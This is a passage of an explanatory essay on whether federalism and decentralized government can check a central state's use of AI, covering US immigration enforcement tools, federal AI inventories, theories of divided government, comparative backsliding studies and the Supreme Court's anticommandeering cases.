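# Federalism and Decentralized Government as Checks on AI-Enabled Central Power

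## Divided government and what AI offers a central state

Federalism is a constitutional division of power in which the central government cannot abolish the regional governments or take over their powers by ordinary law. The United States, Germany, Canada and Australia are federations. Defenders of federalism have long held that it protects liberty, since a ruler who wants to misuse the state has to work through officials who answer to other voters. Artificial intelligence bears on that claim because central governments now use it to link records, recognize faces and pick people to investigate. That work used to take large numbers of officials, many of them employed by a state, province or city.

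### Federal, decentralized and devolved

Unlike a unitary state, a federation entrenches its division of power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a constitution typically fixes that division, and neither the common government nor a member unit can change it alone. In a unitary state, the national legislature can usually revoke any authority it has handed down. Da Silva (2023), in *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*, draws the same distinction in terms of who can decide what, and when. In a federation, at least two bodies each hold final decision-making power over some subject, while in France or Israel one central body holds all of that power.

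In a decentralized system, the centre hands tasks or powers to lower governments and may be able to take them back. Devolution is the British name for an ambitious version of this, in which the centre sets up an elected regional legislature and lets it make laws. Westminster created a parliament for Northern Ireland in 1920 and abolished it by an ordinary act in 1973, which it could not have done to a state in a federation. The separation of powers divides power among the legislature, executive and courts within one level of government. A country can have this without federalism, as France does. Da Silva treats the two as distinct, while allowing that a federation may need judicial review.

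Germany and the United States are both federations, but they divide the work of government differently. American federal agencies mostly enforce federal law with their own employees, while state governments enforce state law. Germany's constitution, the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), protects the country's division into regional states, called Länder, even against constitutional amendment. Its eighth chapter, *The Execution of Federal Laws and Administration*, makes the Länder execute federal laws "in their own right" unless the Basic Law provides otherwise. The Länder therefore administer far more federal law than American states do, though they make fewer laws of their own.

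France has elected regional, departmental and communal councils, but in 2015 the national parliament cut the number of regions in metropolitan France from 22 to 13 by ordinary law. In China local governments do most of the public spending, and by that measure the country is among the more decentralized in the world. They also often try out policies before the centre adopts them. But the constitution places them under the unified leadership of the State Council, the central cabinet, which can annul their decisions, and the Communist Party controls the appointment of provincial leaders. Provinces can delay carrying out central orders, but they have no legally protected right to refuse them.

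A subnational government is any government below the national level, such as a German Land, a French region or an American county. American cities and counties are in a weaker position than their states. They are legally creations of the state, and although many state constitutions grant them some home rule, the state legislature can often overrule them. If a city refuses a federal request, its state government may order it to comply.

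### The American legal terms

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, makes the Constitution, treaties and federal laws that conform to the Constitution the supreme law of the land, and requires state judges to apply them over conflicting state law. The Tenth Amendment, ratified in 1791, reserves to the states or the people every power that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor forbids to the states, so the federal government needs constitutional authority for whatever it does. The Supreme Court once dismissed the amendment as a truism, but since 1992 it has used the amendment as the basis for the anticommandeering rule, which bars the federal government from ordering states or their officials to enact or carry out federal policy.

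The kind of legal command a government relies on also matters. A statute passed by Congress stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is the president's written instruction to the executive branch. It must rest on the Constitution or a statute, it cannot by itself repeal a state's law, and the next president can revoke it in a day. An injunction is a judge's order to particular parties to do something or stop doing it. It often lasts only while a case proceeds, and a higher court can suspend it.

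The federal government's lists of its AI systems show why it matters whether a requirement rests on an executive order or a statute. President Trump ordered agencies to compile the lists in 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into a statute, which the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* identifies as the Advancing American AI Act. The lists continued to appear after Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

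### Staff, data, authority and access

A central government often needs staff, data, legal authority and physical access from lower governments. It rarely needs all of them for the same task, and a lower government can withhold each in a different way.

Central governments have depended on state and local governments for staff longer than for anything else. State and local police in the United States outnumber federal officers several times over, and the anticommandeering rule lets a state tell its employees not to spend working hours on a federal task. German federal ministries rely even more heavily on Land officials, but a Land cannot lawfully stop administering a federal law it objects to. It can fight the law in the Bundesrat, the chamber where the Länder vote on national legislation, or in the Constitutional Court.

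The data a central government wants may be held in systems it does not own. American states issue driver's licenses, run benefit programs and register voters. Many cities operate automated license plate readers, camera systems that keep a searchable record of passing vehicles' plates, with the time and place. Some of this information goes into data pools, shared stores of personal records that several levels of government contribute to and can access. A subnational government can refuse a request for records, close an outside agency's account, delete records early or never collect them. A later court order can still reach any records that exist.

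Legal authority is less visible. For example, federal immigration officials can deputize local police only under a written agreement, which a sheriff or a state can decline to sign. A state can also repeal the offence under which its own officers were making arrests. Physical access covers jails, courthouses, schools and public hospitals. A local government can require a judge's warrant before federal officers enter the parts of these buildings closed to the public, but it cannot keep those officers off the street.

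All of these are forms of noncooperation, in which a subnational government refuses to lend its staff, property or data to central enforcement. Hiding a wanted person or blocking a federal vehicle is instead obstruction, for which a state has no legal protection under the Supremacy Clause.

### What AI adds

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, offers the clearest examples, because its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has to publish short descriptions of its AI systems. DHS's entry for *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* says that officers lose time finding addresses in rap sheets and warrants, where they appear in unstructured, hard-to-read form. Generative AI extracts the addresses so that officers can build leads from them. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where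 to detain and arrest* reports that the tool, which ICE calls ELITE, belongs to a larger set of analytics systems built by the company Palantir. ELITE attaches confidence scores to its results, and ICE uses it to identify targets and decide where to send officers, so linking records and ranking people become steps in one process.

ICE officers in the field can use the phone app described in DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry to check a person's identity without consulting several separate systems. Bloomberg News reported in *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents have used it on protesters as well as on suspected undocumented immigrants. DHS itself maintains that collection of images. A state that refuses to share its driver's license photographs therefore withholds less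 than it would have when the federal government had few pictures of its own. License plates are different because local governments own so many of the cameras.

Federal agencies also use AI for office work. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* entry describes a system that uses a language model to summarize and sort tips from the public so that staff reach urgent ones sooner. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that officials at the Administration for Children and Families, a federal agency that funds many state and local programs, use two tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programs.

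Automated adjudication, the use of software to decide individual cases, has gone furthest in benefits. New York State's labor department lets algorithms score unemployment claims and suspend or deny payments, often with no human involved at the early stages. *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase*, a FedScoop article by two McKinsey partners, urges federal agencies to go further and let AI handle routine benefits claims in a single pass, leaving the difficult ones to caseworkers. The partners have a commercial interest in such projects, but staff cuts also push agencies toward automation. After cuts at the Agriculture Department, a technology official there called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

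In all of these cases, AI increases enforcement capacity, the number of cases a government can detect, decide and act on with the people, data and tools it has. It relieves a shortage of clerks and analysts much more readily than a shortage of officers, cells or judges. Suppose an officer spends half the day reading records and the other half making arrests. Software that does all the reading lets the officer make at most twice as many arrests, because each arrest still takes the officer's time. Whether machines could eventually replace officers and judges too is a separate question.

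### How much AI the federal government uses

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, completed its official inventory of federal AI uses for 2025 in April 2026. The consolidated inventory lists 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, 447, ahead of NASA with 425 and Veterans Affairs with 367. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts only 1,818 of the 3,611 as in operation or in pilot, since agencies also list projects that are still in development or have been retired.

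GovExec put the rise in the total at 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69 percent, because they started from different 2024 totals. GovExec used 1,757, and the Brookings figures imply about 2,130. Some of the growth also reflects a change in what was counted. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA in either year, growth on the Brookings base is about 50 percent.

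Law enforcement's share of federal AI uses matters more to the question of central power than the total number. Brookings counted 170 law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, 54 percent of the department's list, and 86 at DHS, 36 percent of its list. ICE's AI uses nearly doubled in a year to 51, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Using a broader measure, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found 151 DHS uses that mention immigration or the border or that came from the immigration and customs agencies.

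Agencies across the government labelled 445 AI uses "high-impact", which under current rules means that AI output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. Agencies have considerable discretion in applying that test. DHS first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then determined that it was not. Brookings also found that agencies had omitted some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation.

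The inventory is a poor gauge of power in other respects. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report ordinary commercial software in bulk, and the Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt. Brookings notes that the lists also omit any use of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. A tool that searches a billion faces counts as one use, as does a chatbot that answers office questions. Growth also may not continue at this pace. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reported in November 2026 that the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, expected federal use to slow over the following eight to ten months as cheap introductory contracts ran out.

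### Different uses at different levels

No inventory like the federal one covers all the states and cities. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, instead compared thirty cases, ten from each level of government, and sorted them by main function. "Control" covers systems that detect violations, monitor people, restrict access to benefits or automate coercive decisions. "Support" covers systems that widen access to services, cut paperwork or inform decisions without directly penalizing anyone.

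| Level | Control | Support | Mixed | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal | 5 | 4 | 1 | Face matching at borders, tax audits, weather forecasting |
| State | 4 | 6 | 0 | Fraud scoring for unemployment claims, homelessness prevention |
| Municipal | 2 | 8 | 0 | Housing permits, traffic signals, building-code violations |

Dedyaev concludes that control dominates at the federal level and support dominates in the cities. The municipal claim fits the count better than the federal one, where control leads by one case. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Dedyaev classifies the Postal Service's parcel-sorting system as control, and a Pittsburgh-area prosecutor's system that includes facial recognition as support. Reclassifying the parcel system alone would give support the lead at the federal level. Two of the state cases are Colorado and Texas laws that regulate AI,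 and several others come from counties or local bodies. Thirty hand-picked examples can illustrate a pattern but cannot establish how common it is.

Dedyaev notes that all levels of government use the same AI techniques, but federal agencies apply them to national registries, while cities apply them to data they collect themselves, such as street images, traffic readings and residents' service requests. Local governments thus hold detailed records of daily life that a national registry lacks, and a central agency has reason to want them.

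### Ability or convenience

When a lower government refuses to cooperate, the central government may lose the ability to act, or it may lose only a convenience. An observer can tell which by watching what the centre does next. Suppose a state closes its license records to immigration officers. If arrests in the state fall and stay down, the refusal took away an ability. If the officers buy similar records from a data broker or get them through a neighbouring state, and arrests recover within a few months, the state withheld only a convenience.

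Many refusals probably fall in between, because substitutes take money and time. A government that has to send its own officers to find each person can still reach anyone it badly wants, but it may not be able to reach a hundred thousand people in a year. The test therefore also has to measure how many cases the centre can handle with the lower government's help, how many it can handle without it, and how much AI narrows the gap.

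## Does dividing government protect liberty?

A state can withhold officers or records from a central government, but it will do so only if its leaders have a reason to resist. That independence also lets a state mistreat its own residents. Defenders of federalism make several separate claims: rival governments watch each other, regional offices help an opposition survive, people can move away from a bad government, people feel loyal to their region, and a clear boundary lets everyone see when a ruler has gone too far. Critics dispute each one. Researchers can now test the general claim that dividing government protects liberty, because many countries have experienced democratic backsliding, in which elected governments gradually weaken elections, courts and other limits on their own power.

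### Rival governments

James Madison made the classic argument for dividing government in 1788 in the *Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. In No. 51 he wrote that the Constitution would divide power between two levels of government and then among the branches of each, giving the people's rights "a double security". Officials at each level would defend their own authority out of ambition, whatever their principles. In No. 46 he predicted that a federal measure that a state disliked would meet public anger, protests from the governor, obstructive state laws and perhaps a "refusal to co-operate with the officers of the Union". If the federal government threatened every state at once, the states would write to each other and plan a common resistance.

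Madison also estimated that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, while the state militias would number nearly half a million. That ratio no longer holds, but his argument rested partly on how many people a central government needs to enforce its will, and AI can lower that number.

The political scientist William Riker doubted that two levels of government would necessarily be rivals. In *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964), he pointed to federations under dictators and to free countries without federalism, such as Britain. He argued that how far a federation centralizes depends largely on its political parties. When one party runs both levels, a governor who obstructs the president harms their own party and perhaps their own career. Madison wrote before modern parties existed and did not account for this.

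Riker's comparison shows that a country can have either federalism or freedom without the other, but it doesn't show whether federalism makes freedom more likely. Germany's experience in 1933 is just as ambiguous. The Nazi government evidently regarded the Länder as an obstacle, since it brought them under central control within months of taking office, but they did not delay it for long.

### Offices, money and a platform

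A party that loses a national election loses control of the ministries and the national budget. In a federation it may still run several states, where it can employ its people, show that it can govern and attract press coverage. According to *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), local leaders with their own power base can become serious candidates for national office if they perform well. Successful autocrats prevent this by making local politicians depend on the national leader for their posts.

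Venezuela's history closely matches the first half of that account. The country began electing its governors directly around 1990, and by 1998 regional parties held 10 of the 23 governorships. Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in 1998. His main opponents in 1998, 2000, 2006 and 2012 had all been governors (Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak 2024, *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*).

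Venezuela's opposition still lost. The states raised almost no revenue of their own, and Chávez steered oil money into programs that the national government controlled. Before the 2008 regional elections, the national electoral council disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates. Prosecutors then drove Manuel Rosales, who had run against Chávez in 2006, into exile. Regional office gave the opposition a following and candidates, but that was not enough to protect it while the national government controlled the money, the prosecutors and the electoral council.

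### Moving away

The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes the case for exit, or voting with one's feet, in *Free to Move* (2020). One ballot almost never decides a national election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. A family thatchooses where to live gets what it chose, so it has good reason to learn about taxes, schools and police. Governments that want to keep their taxpayers have an incentive to treat them well. One of Somin's examples is the migration of millions of Black Americans out of the South under Jim Crow, the system of state and local laws that enforced racial segregation.

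Moving is expensive, and people cannot take their land or their relatives' jobs with them. Those whom a government treats worst are often the least able to leave. A larger problem for limiting central power is that exit restrains the federal government much less than it restrains the states, because a person who moves from Texas to Illinois still lives under the same federal government.

Moving to another state can still help protect people from the federal government where states differ in how much they cooperate with it. An immigrant probably runs a lower risk of arrest after moving from a county where the sheriff works with federal agents to a state that restricts such help. That advantage shrinks if federal agents can search address records and license plate readings for the whole country at once, because they can then find records of the new home as easily as those of the old one.

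### Regional loyalty

Most federations have a few large provinces with fixed boundaries, and in many of them a province coincides with a language or a people. In *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties* (2007), the political theorist Jacob Levy notes that this design is poorly suited to making governments compete for residents, which would call for many small units with boundaries that are easy to redraw. He argues that the design serves liberty because a constitutional division of power needs people willing to defend it, and people will take greater risks for a province like Quebec than for an administrative district. Their loyalty gives provincial leaders a following that the centre cannot easily win over.

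Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin think Americans have little of this kind of loyalty left. In a 1994 article subtitled *Some Notes on a National Neurosis*, and again in a 2008 book, they argue that people credit federalism with the benefits of decentralization. Local participation, experiments and policies that suit local tastes all come from letting lower governments make decisions, which a unitary state can do whenever it's useful. Federalism adds only a rule that the central government can't take that power back. Feeley and Rubin see this rule as a compromise for countries whose peoples would otherwise refuse to share a government, and they think the United States no longer needs it.

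Much praise of federalism is really praise of decentralization. The claim that federalism protects liberty is the exception, because it depends on the law preventing the central government from withdrawing local authority. If the law allows it, a central government that wants to abuse its power will withdraw any local authority that gets in its way.

Their point about identity is harder to answer, though party loyalty now supplies some of the motive to resist that state loyalty once did. A Democrat in California may want the state to resist a Republican president without feeling especially Californian. But that motive disappears when a Democrat becomes president, and Republican states then begin to resist. Regional loyalty has also served bad causes, including the defence of slavery and segregation.

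### A boundary that people can see

Many people who object to a ruler's conduct will still do nothing, because resisting alone is dangerous. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. A small game with illustrative numbers shows the problem.

Suppose a ruler governs two regions, North and South, and each has 8 units of wealth as long as the ruler respects its rights. The ruler can seize 3 units from either region or from both. Resisting costs a region 1 unit, and a seizure fails only if both regions resist. The table shows each region's final wealth, with the North's first.

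| Who resists | Ruler seizes from both | Ruler seizes from the North only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 5, 5 | 5, 8 |
| North alone | 4, 5 | 4, 8 |
| South alone | 5, 4 | 5, 7 |
| Both | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

When the ruler seizes from both regions, they do best by resisting together, which leaves each with 7. A region that resists alone gets 4, less than the 5 it would keep by giving in. Each therefore resists only if it expects the other to do so. Joint resistance and joint submission are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each region expects the other to do.

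A cleverer ruler seizes from the North only. The South then keeps 8 units if it stays out and 7 if it helps the North resist, so it stays out. The North foresees this and submits. If the ruler passes 1 of the 3 stolen units to the South, the South has 9, which gives it a reason to support the seizure.

The South has a reason to help only if it looks further ahead. Suppose the North will abandon the South later if the South abandons it now. The South loses 1 unit by helping today and would lose 3 in a later seizure, so helping is worthwhile if staying out would add more than a one-in-three chance of that seizure.

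A constitution can make this kind of cooperation easier by settling in advance what counts as an attack on everyone. Federal boundaries can work well for this because violations are easy to see. If central troops take over a provincial police headquarters, people in every province can see it and know that the others have too. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), de Figueiredo and Weingast apply the idea to whole federations. A centre strong enough to provide common goods and hold the states to their obligations is also strong enough to take over their powers, and a constitution helps the states agree on when to punish the centre.

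In most modern federations, central and regional governments share responsibility for so many subjects that people can honestly disagree about which has overstepped. Partisans also judge the same act differently depending on who commits it. Overstepping is even harder to detect when it involves surveillance, because people outside an agency don't normally see its database searches.

Officials who carry out a ruler's orders also face a coordination problem, because each runs less risk in refusing if others refuse too. Dragu and Polborn argue that widely known human rights laws help administrators predict how their colleagues will react to an order that violates rights. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, add that officials have less fear of punishment for disobeying an unlawful order if they think lawful government is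 likely to return. If enough of them disobey, the ruler gains nothing by giving the order. The model works only for violations that are clear to everyone, and Naqvi and his co-authors acknowledge that they leave out gradual erosion. It also applies only while the ruler needs the officials, and an agency that replaces a hundred clerks with a matching program no longer depends on their cooperation.

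### When the danger comes from the states

Madison feared the states at least as much as the central government. Before the Constitutional Convention of 1787 he wanted to give Congress a veto over state laws. In *Federalist* No. 10 he argued that an oppressive majority forms more easily in a small republic than in a large one, because a small republic contains fewer competing interests.

In 1964, the political scientist William Riker concluded that "if in the United States one disapproves of racism, one should disapprove of federalism." From the end of the nineteenth century, southern states had used their control of elections, courts and police to keep most Black citizens from voting, and it took federal power to break the system. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort Black students into a high school in Little Rock, after the governor of Arkansas had used the state's National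 Guard to keep them out. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let the federal government send its own examiners to register voters. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents on the voter rolls rose from about 7 percent before the act to about 60 percent by 1967.

Edward Gibson's *Boundary Control* (2012) explains how authoritarian provinces survive inside democratic countries. Their rulers try to keep local conflicts local by controlling every channel through which opponents could find allies in the capital. They also deliver votes or legislative support to national leaders, who leave them alone in return. These regimes are most vulnerable when the opposition brings in national parties, courts or officials. Gibson compares the old American South with provinces in Argentina and Mexico. In one of these provinces, Santiago del Estero in northern Argentina, a married couple dominated politics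 until the national government took over the province in 2004.

Gibson's account goes against the usual advice, because a strong boundary around a province protects an abusive governor as well as protecting residents from an abusive centre. In Russia under Vladimir Putin, federalism was strongest in the regions with the weakest local democracy. Eaton's *What Can Latin America Tell Us about Subnational Democratic Erosion* applies the Latin American research to the United States, which scholars had mostly compared with its own past.

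The national government has often protected minorities from the states, but only when the people running it wanted to. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 put federal power behind slaveholders, and several northern states passed laws to protect people accused of being fugitives. In the 1960s, federal examiners registered Black voters in Mississippi, but the FBI also wiretapped Martin Luther King. Minorities have at times needed each level of government to protect them from the other, so a rule that always favoured one level would have failed them at some point.

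### Leverage from inside federal programs

The claims so far treat a state as an outsider with its own powers, but much of American government depends on states to run large programs for Washington. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009) argue in *Uncooperative Federalism* that running these programs gives states another kind of power, which they compare to a servant's power over a master.

States can resist the federal government partly because it depends on them and cannot easily hire enough people to replace them. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may take over from a state whose plan for controlling pollution is inadequate, but it has lacked the staff to do so. When the EPA required states to inspect vehicle emissions, some submitted no plan and others ran programs that did not work. The agency let California keep a form of testing it had tried to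 rule out, then offered other states the same terms.

State officials also know the programs and the federal staff who supervise them. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken cite research on French mayors, who have had more influence over national policy than American mayors even though France is far more centralized. French mayors have this influence partly because they deal with the central ministries all the time. State officials answer to voters at home, who may dislike the federal policy and reward a governor for resisting it.

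States have used this position to influence national policy. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wisconsin and Michigan obtained federal permission to experiment with welfare. Both built programs around work requirements, and Wisconsin added a two-year limit on benefits. Congress adopted much of their approach nationwide in 1996.

Resistance to the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened federal surveillance powers, was more direct. Eight state legislatures passed resolutions against the act, and five of them declared that their state would not help enforce the parts they considered unconstitutional. Alaska told its agencies not to record or share intelligence information, including library, medical and financial records, without reasonable suspicion of a crime. The resolutions show that states were willing to object, but not whether federal investigators obtained fewer records as a result.

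Under the older ideal of separate spheres, each government acts in its own policy areas without interference, and a state is free because it does not work for the federal government. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken conclude nearly the opposite. They would have courts allow more commandeering, in which the federal government orders states to carry out its programs, because a state that runs a federal program can resist from the inside. They would also have courts allow less preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law.

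Gerken and other legal scholars developed this approach in a symposium. Its introduction, *Federalism as the New Nationalism* (2014), separates federalism entirely from state sovereignty. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, saw the symposium as confirming an old suspicion that "cooperative federalism" was a cover for the growth of federal power.

The critics have identified a real weakness. States that run federal programs have power only while the federal government needs them, and Bulman-Pozen and Gerken acknowledge that it can take back the discretion it has given them. If software could check benefit claims or emissions reports without state staff, states would lose much of their leverage. States also collect records to run these programs, and federal officials may later want those records for something else. Powers that states hold separately from the federal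 government avoid these problems, but they give a state less to bargain with, since Washington can often ignore how the state uses them.

### Federalism and backsliding across countries

Kaufman and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether federalism stops elected rulers from dismantling democracy. They used scores from V-Dem, a project in which country experts rate political institutions, to identify the 105 countries that had been democracies for at least eight consecutive years between 1974 and 2021. Of these, 18 were federal. They counted a country as backsliding if its liberal democracy score fell well below its earlier peak and at least two other democracy indices also declined.

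Four of the 18 federal democracies (22 percent) backslid, as did 17 of the 87 unitary ones (20 percent). Two of those four federations became autocracies, compared with nine of the 17 unitary states. The decline was somewhat steeper and faster in the federations. None of these differences was statistically significant, and measures of how much power regional governments held predicted backsliding no better than the federal label did.

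The sample is too small to show much about whether federalism has a modest effect. Four cases in 18 are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 6 to 48 percent, so a comparison of this size might well miss an effect even if federalism halved or doubled the risk of backsliding. Federations also tend to be large and diverse countries, and those traits may affect democracy independently. The finding does rule out the strongest form of the classic argument, that a federal constitution reliably keeps tyrants out.

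The same study then looks at the four federations that backslid. According to the study, federalism should help only if the states control important functions of government and enough states are run by opponents, or by members of the ruling party who remain independent of its leader.

| Country and leader | What the states controlled | Who ran the states | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Trump, 2017–21 | Elections, their own courts and police | Republicans had full control of 22 of 50 | Remained a democracy |
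| Brazil, Bolsonaro, 2019–23 | Large budgets, police and some courts, but not elections | The president's allies won 13 of 27 governorships, then split | Remained a democracy |
| Venezuela, Chávez and Maduro, from 1999 | Little revenue, no control of courts or elections | The opposition won only two governorships in 2004 | Became an autocracy |
| India, Modi, from 2014 | Limited powers, open to central intervention | The ruling party and its partners held 21 of 29 by 2018 | Fell below the study's threshold for democracy by 2019 |

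The American case best fits the idea that dividing government protects liberty. After losing the 2020 election, Donald Trump needed state officials or judges to change the result. The 22 states under full Republican control had 219 electoral votes, short of the 270 needed to win. Trump and his allies lost 61 of 62 lawsuits, most of them in state courts. Party control was only part of the reason he failed, since Georgia's top election official, a Republican, refused his request to "find" the votes he needed.

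Brazil is a less clear case of federalism protecting liberty, because national courts run its elections. They confirmed Jair Bolsonaro's defeat in 2022 quickly, without the long litigation that followed the American vote. Kaufman and colleagues argue that Bolsonaro could not capture those courts because Brazil's many parties have strong local roots and never gave him a disciplined majority in Congress. That may be right, but federalism would then be an indirect cause. The governors' role in policing is clearer. When state police officers began joining rallies for Bolsonaro, 25 of the 27 governors publicly committed to keeping the police within the law.

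In India, states outside the ruling party's control refused to implement a citizenship law and a national register of citizens that critics considered discriminatory toward Muslims. They slowed the national government but did not stop it. In 2019 parliament turned Jammu and Kashmir, the country's only Muslim-majority state, into a territory under central rule. Under a strict definition of federalism, the national government would not have the power to do this, so it is debatable whether India belongs among the 18 federations. Moving India to the unitary group would lower the federal rate of backsliding from 22 to 18 percent.

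The case studies also cannot show which of the two conditions matters more, because the United States and Brazil largely met both and the other two countries met neither. Party control of the states is linked to a ruler's strength elsewhere. A leader popular enough to win most of the states is probably strong enough to dominate the legislature and pressure the courts. India and Venezuela may therefore have lost their federal checks for the same reason they lost their other checks.

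More recent work has not settled the matter. An article in *Publius*, the main academic journal on federalism, also treats federalism as a conditional constraint on authoritarian rule, according to the summary *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026). The legal scholar James Gardner is more pessimistic. His chapter *Democratic Backsliding in Federal States* argues that the two levels of government are too entangled for either to isolate itself from the other, and concludes that federalism offers no protection "except perhaps in unusual circumstances." The disagreement is partly about how often the right conditions occur, and four cases are too few to establish that.

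### Democracy in the American states

The comparison between countries treats the states as possible obstacles to a national ruler. *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grumbach 2022) measures how democratic the American states themselves are. Its State Democracy Index uses a statistical model to estimate a single underlying score for each state from 51 indicators covering 2000 to 2018. The indicators include waiting times at polling places, voter registration rules and the voting rights of people with felony convictions.

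Grumbach then compared score changes in states where conditions such as party control had changed with score changes over the same years in other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between states and trends that all of them share. Grumbach found that Republican control of the state government dramatically reduced democratic performance, while party competition, polarization and demographic change made little difference. Grumbach's *State Democracy Index 2.0* extends the scores to 2023.

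The method assumes that the states that came under Republican control would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. The result also depends on the choice of indicators. The parties disagree about policies such as same-day registration, and an index that counts these as more democratic will tend to score Democratic states higher. Critics can therefore dispute the size of the effect.

Grumbach suggests that the interests of groups in the national party coalitions, rather than changes within each state, may determine the health of that state's democracy. If so, states act less as independent checks on the central government than as branches of two national parties. Under any president, some states will refuse to cooperate with the federal government and others will offer more help than the law requires, so a resident's protection from central power depends heavily on which party runs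 the state.

### When the argument applies to AI

Divided government can restrain a central government's use of AI only if the central government needs something the regions have. Madison assumed it would need men. To run a face search, the US government needs photographs, which it already has in large numbers. But it may still need local help to detain many of the people it identifies.

To withhold something from the central government, a region also has to control it, both legally and in practice. Venezuela's governors were elected but did not control the revenue or the courts. A city is in a similar position if it owns its cameras but a vendor or the operator of a shared database decides who may search the recordings.

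How many regions must refuse to cooperate with the central government depends on what they are refusing. In an election, a few states can be decisive if no candidate can win without them. A state that refuses to provide staff has an effect even if others cooperate, because police officers from one state cannot easily make arrests in another. But if a state refuses to share records, a cooperative state can still supply information about its residents, because people travel, move and deal with agencies elsewhere. Blocking a data pool therefore requires much wider refusal than blocking a police operation, and party alignment makes wide refusal unlikely.

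In Weingast's game, people must also be able to see when the centre has crossed a boundary. For AI, this requires records of who searched a system and why. The searching agency must be unable to alter these records, and someone with a reason to object must be able to read them. Officials who can refuse an order serve a similar purpose, so it matters whether a person still has to approve each search or arrest.

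Regional governments must also be accountable to someone. A state that withholds its camera records from the federal government can still use them to track the governor's opponents, and its residents may then need a federal court to stop it. Federal courts must therefore be able to obtain those records when residents sue, even if federal police cannot search them freely.

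## The rule against conscripting state officials, and whether it covers data

The law is fairly clear that an American state can refuse to let the federal government use its officers, because the Supreme Court has enforced the anticommandeering rule in cases about radioactive waste, handguns and sports betting. The Court has not decided whether the rule also protects a state's records, which matter more as software takes over reading them.

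### Radioactive waste

After 1979 only three sites, in Nevada, Washington and South Carolina, accepted the low-level radioactive waste that hospitals, laboratories and power plants produce. The governors of those states objected to taking other states' waste. In 1985 Congress made each state responsible for the waste generated within its borders, following a proposal from the National Governors' Association. States that met deadlines for arranging disposal received a share of the surcharges on waste shipments, while those that missed them faced higher charges and could lose access to the existing sites. Any state that still had no way to dispose of its waste by 1996 had to take ownership of the waste if its producer asked, and pay for damage caused by delay.

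In *New York v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the financial and access incentives in a 1985 law on radioactive waste but struck down its ownership provision. That provision made states choose between regulating the waste as Congress directed and taking ownership of it, along with private companies' liabilities. The Court held that Congress could regulate the waste directly but could not order states to do either. New York officials had supported the law, but the Court held that their consent didn't matter because the division of power between the federal and state governments exists to protect individuals.

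Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion also gave a democratic reason for the rule. She wrote, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *New York v. United States (1992)*, that federal coercion weakens accountability because state officials can no longer follow their own voters' views. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that if New York avoided its share of the burden, another state would have to carry it.

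### Handguns

The Brady Act of 1993 required background checks on handgun buyers. The Justice Department had until November 30, 1998 to build a national instant-check system. Until then, the act ordered local police chiefs and sheriffs to make "a reasonable effort" within five business days to find out whether a purchase would be illegal, including by searching state and local records. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued.

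In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for sheriffs who had challenged a federal law requiring them to run background checks on gun buyers. Justice Antonin Scalia conceded that no constitutional text addresses whether Congress can give state officers such orders. He relied instead on earlier decisions, the scarcity of similar federal laws before recent decades, and the structure of the Constitution. Federal power would grow "immeasurably", he wrote, if the federal government could use the police of all fifty states "at no cost to itself". He added that Congress could bypass the president by handing enforcement of federal law to thousands of sheriffs whom the president neither appoints nor controls.

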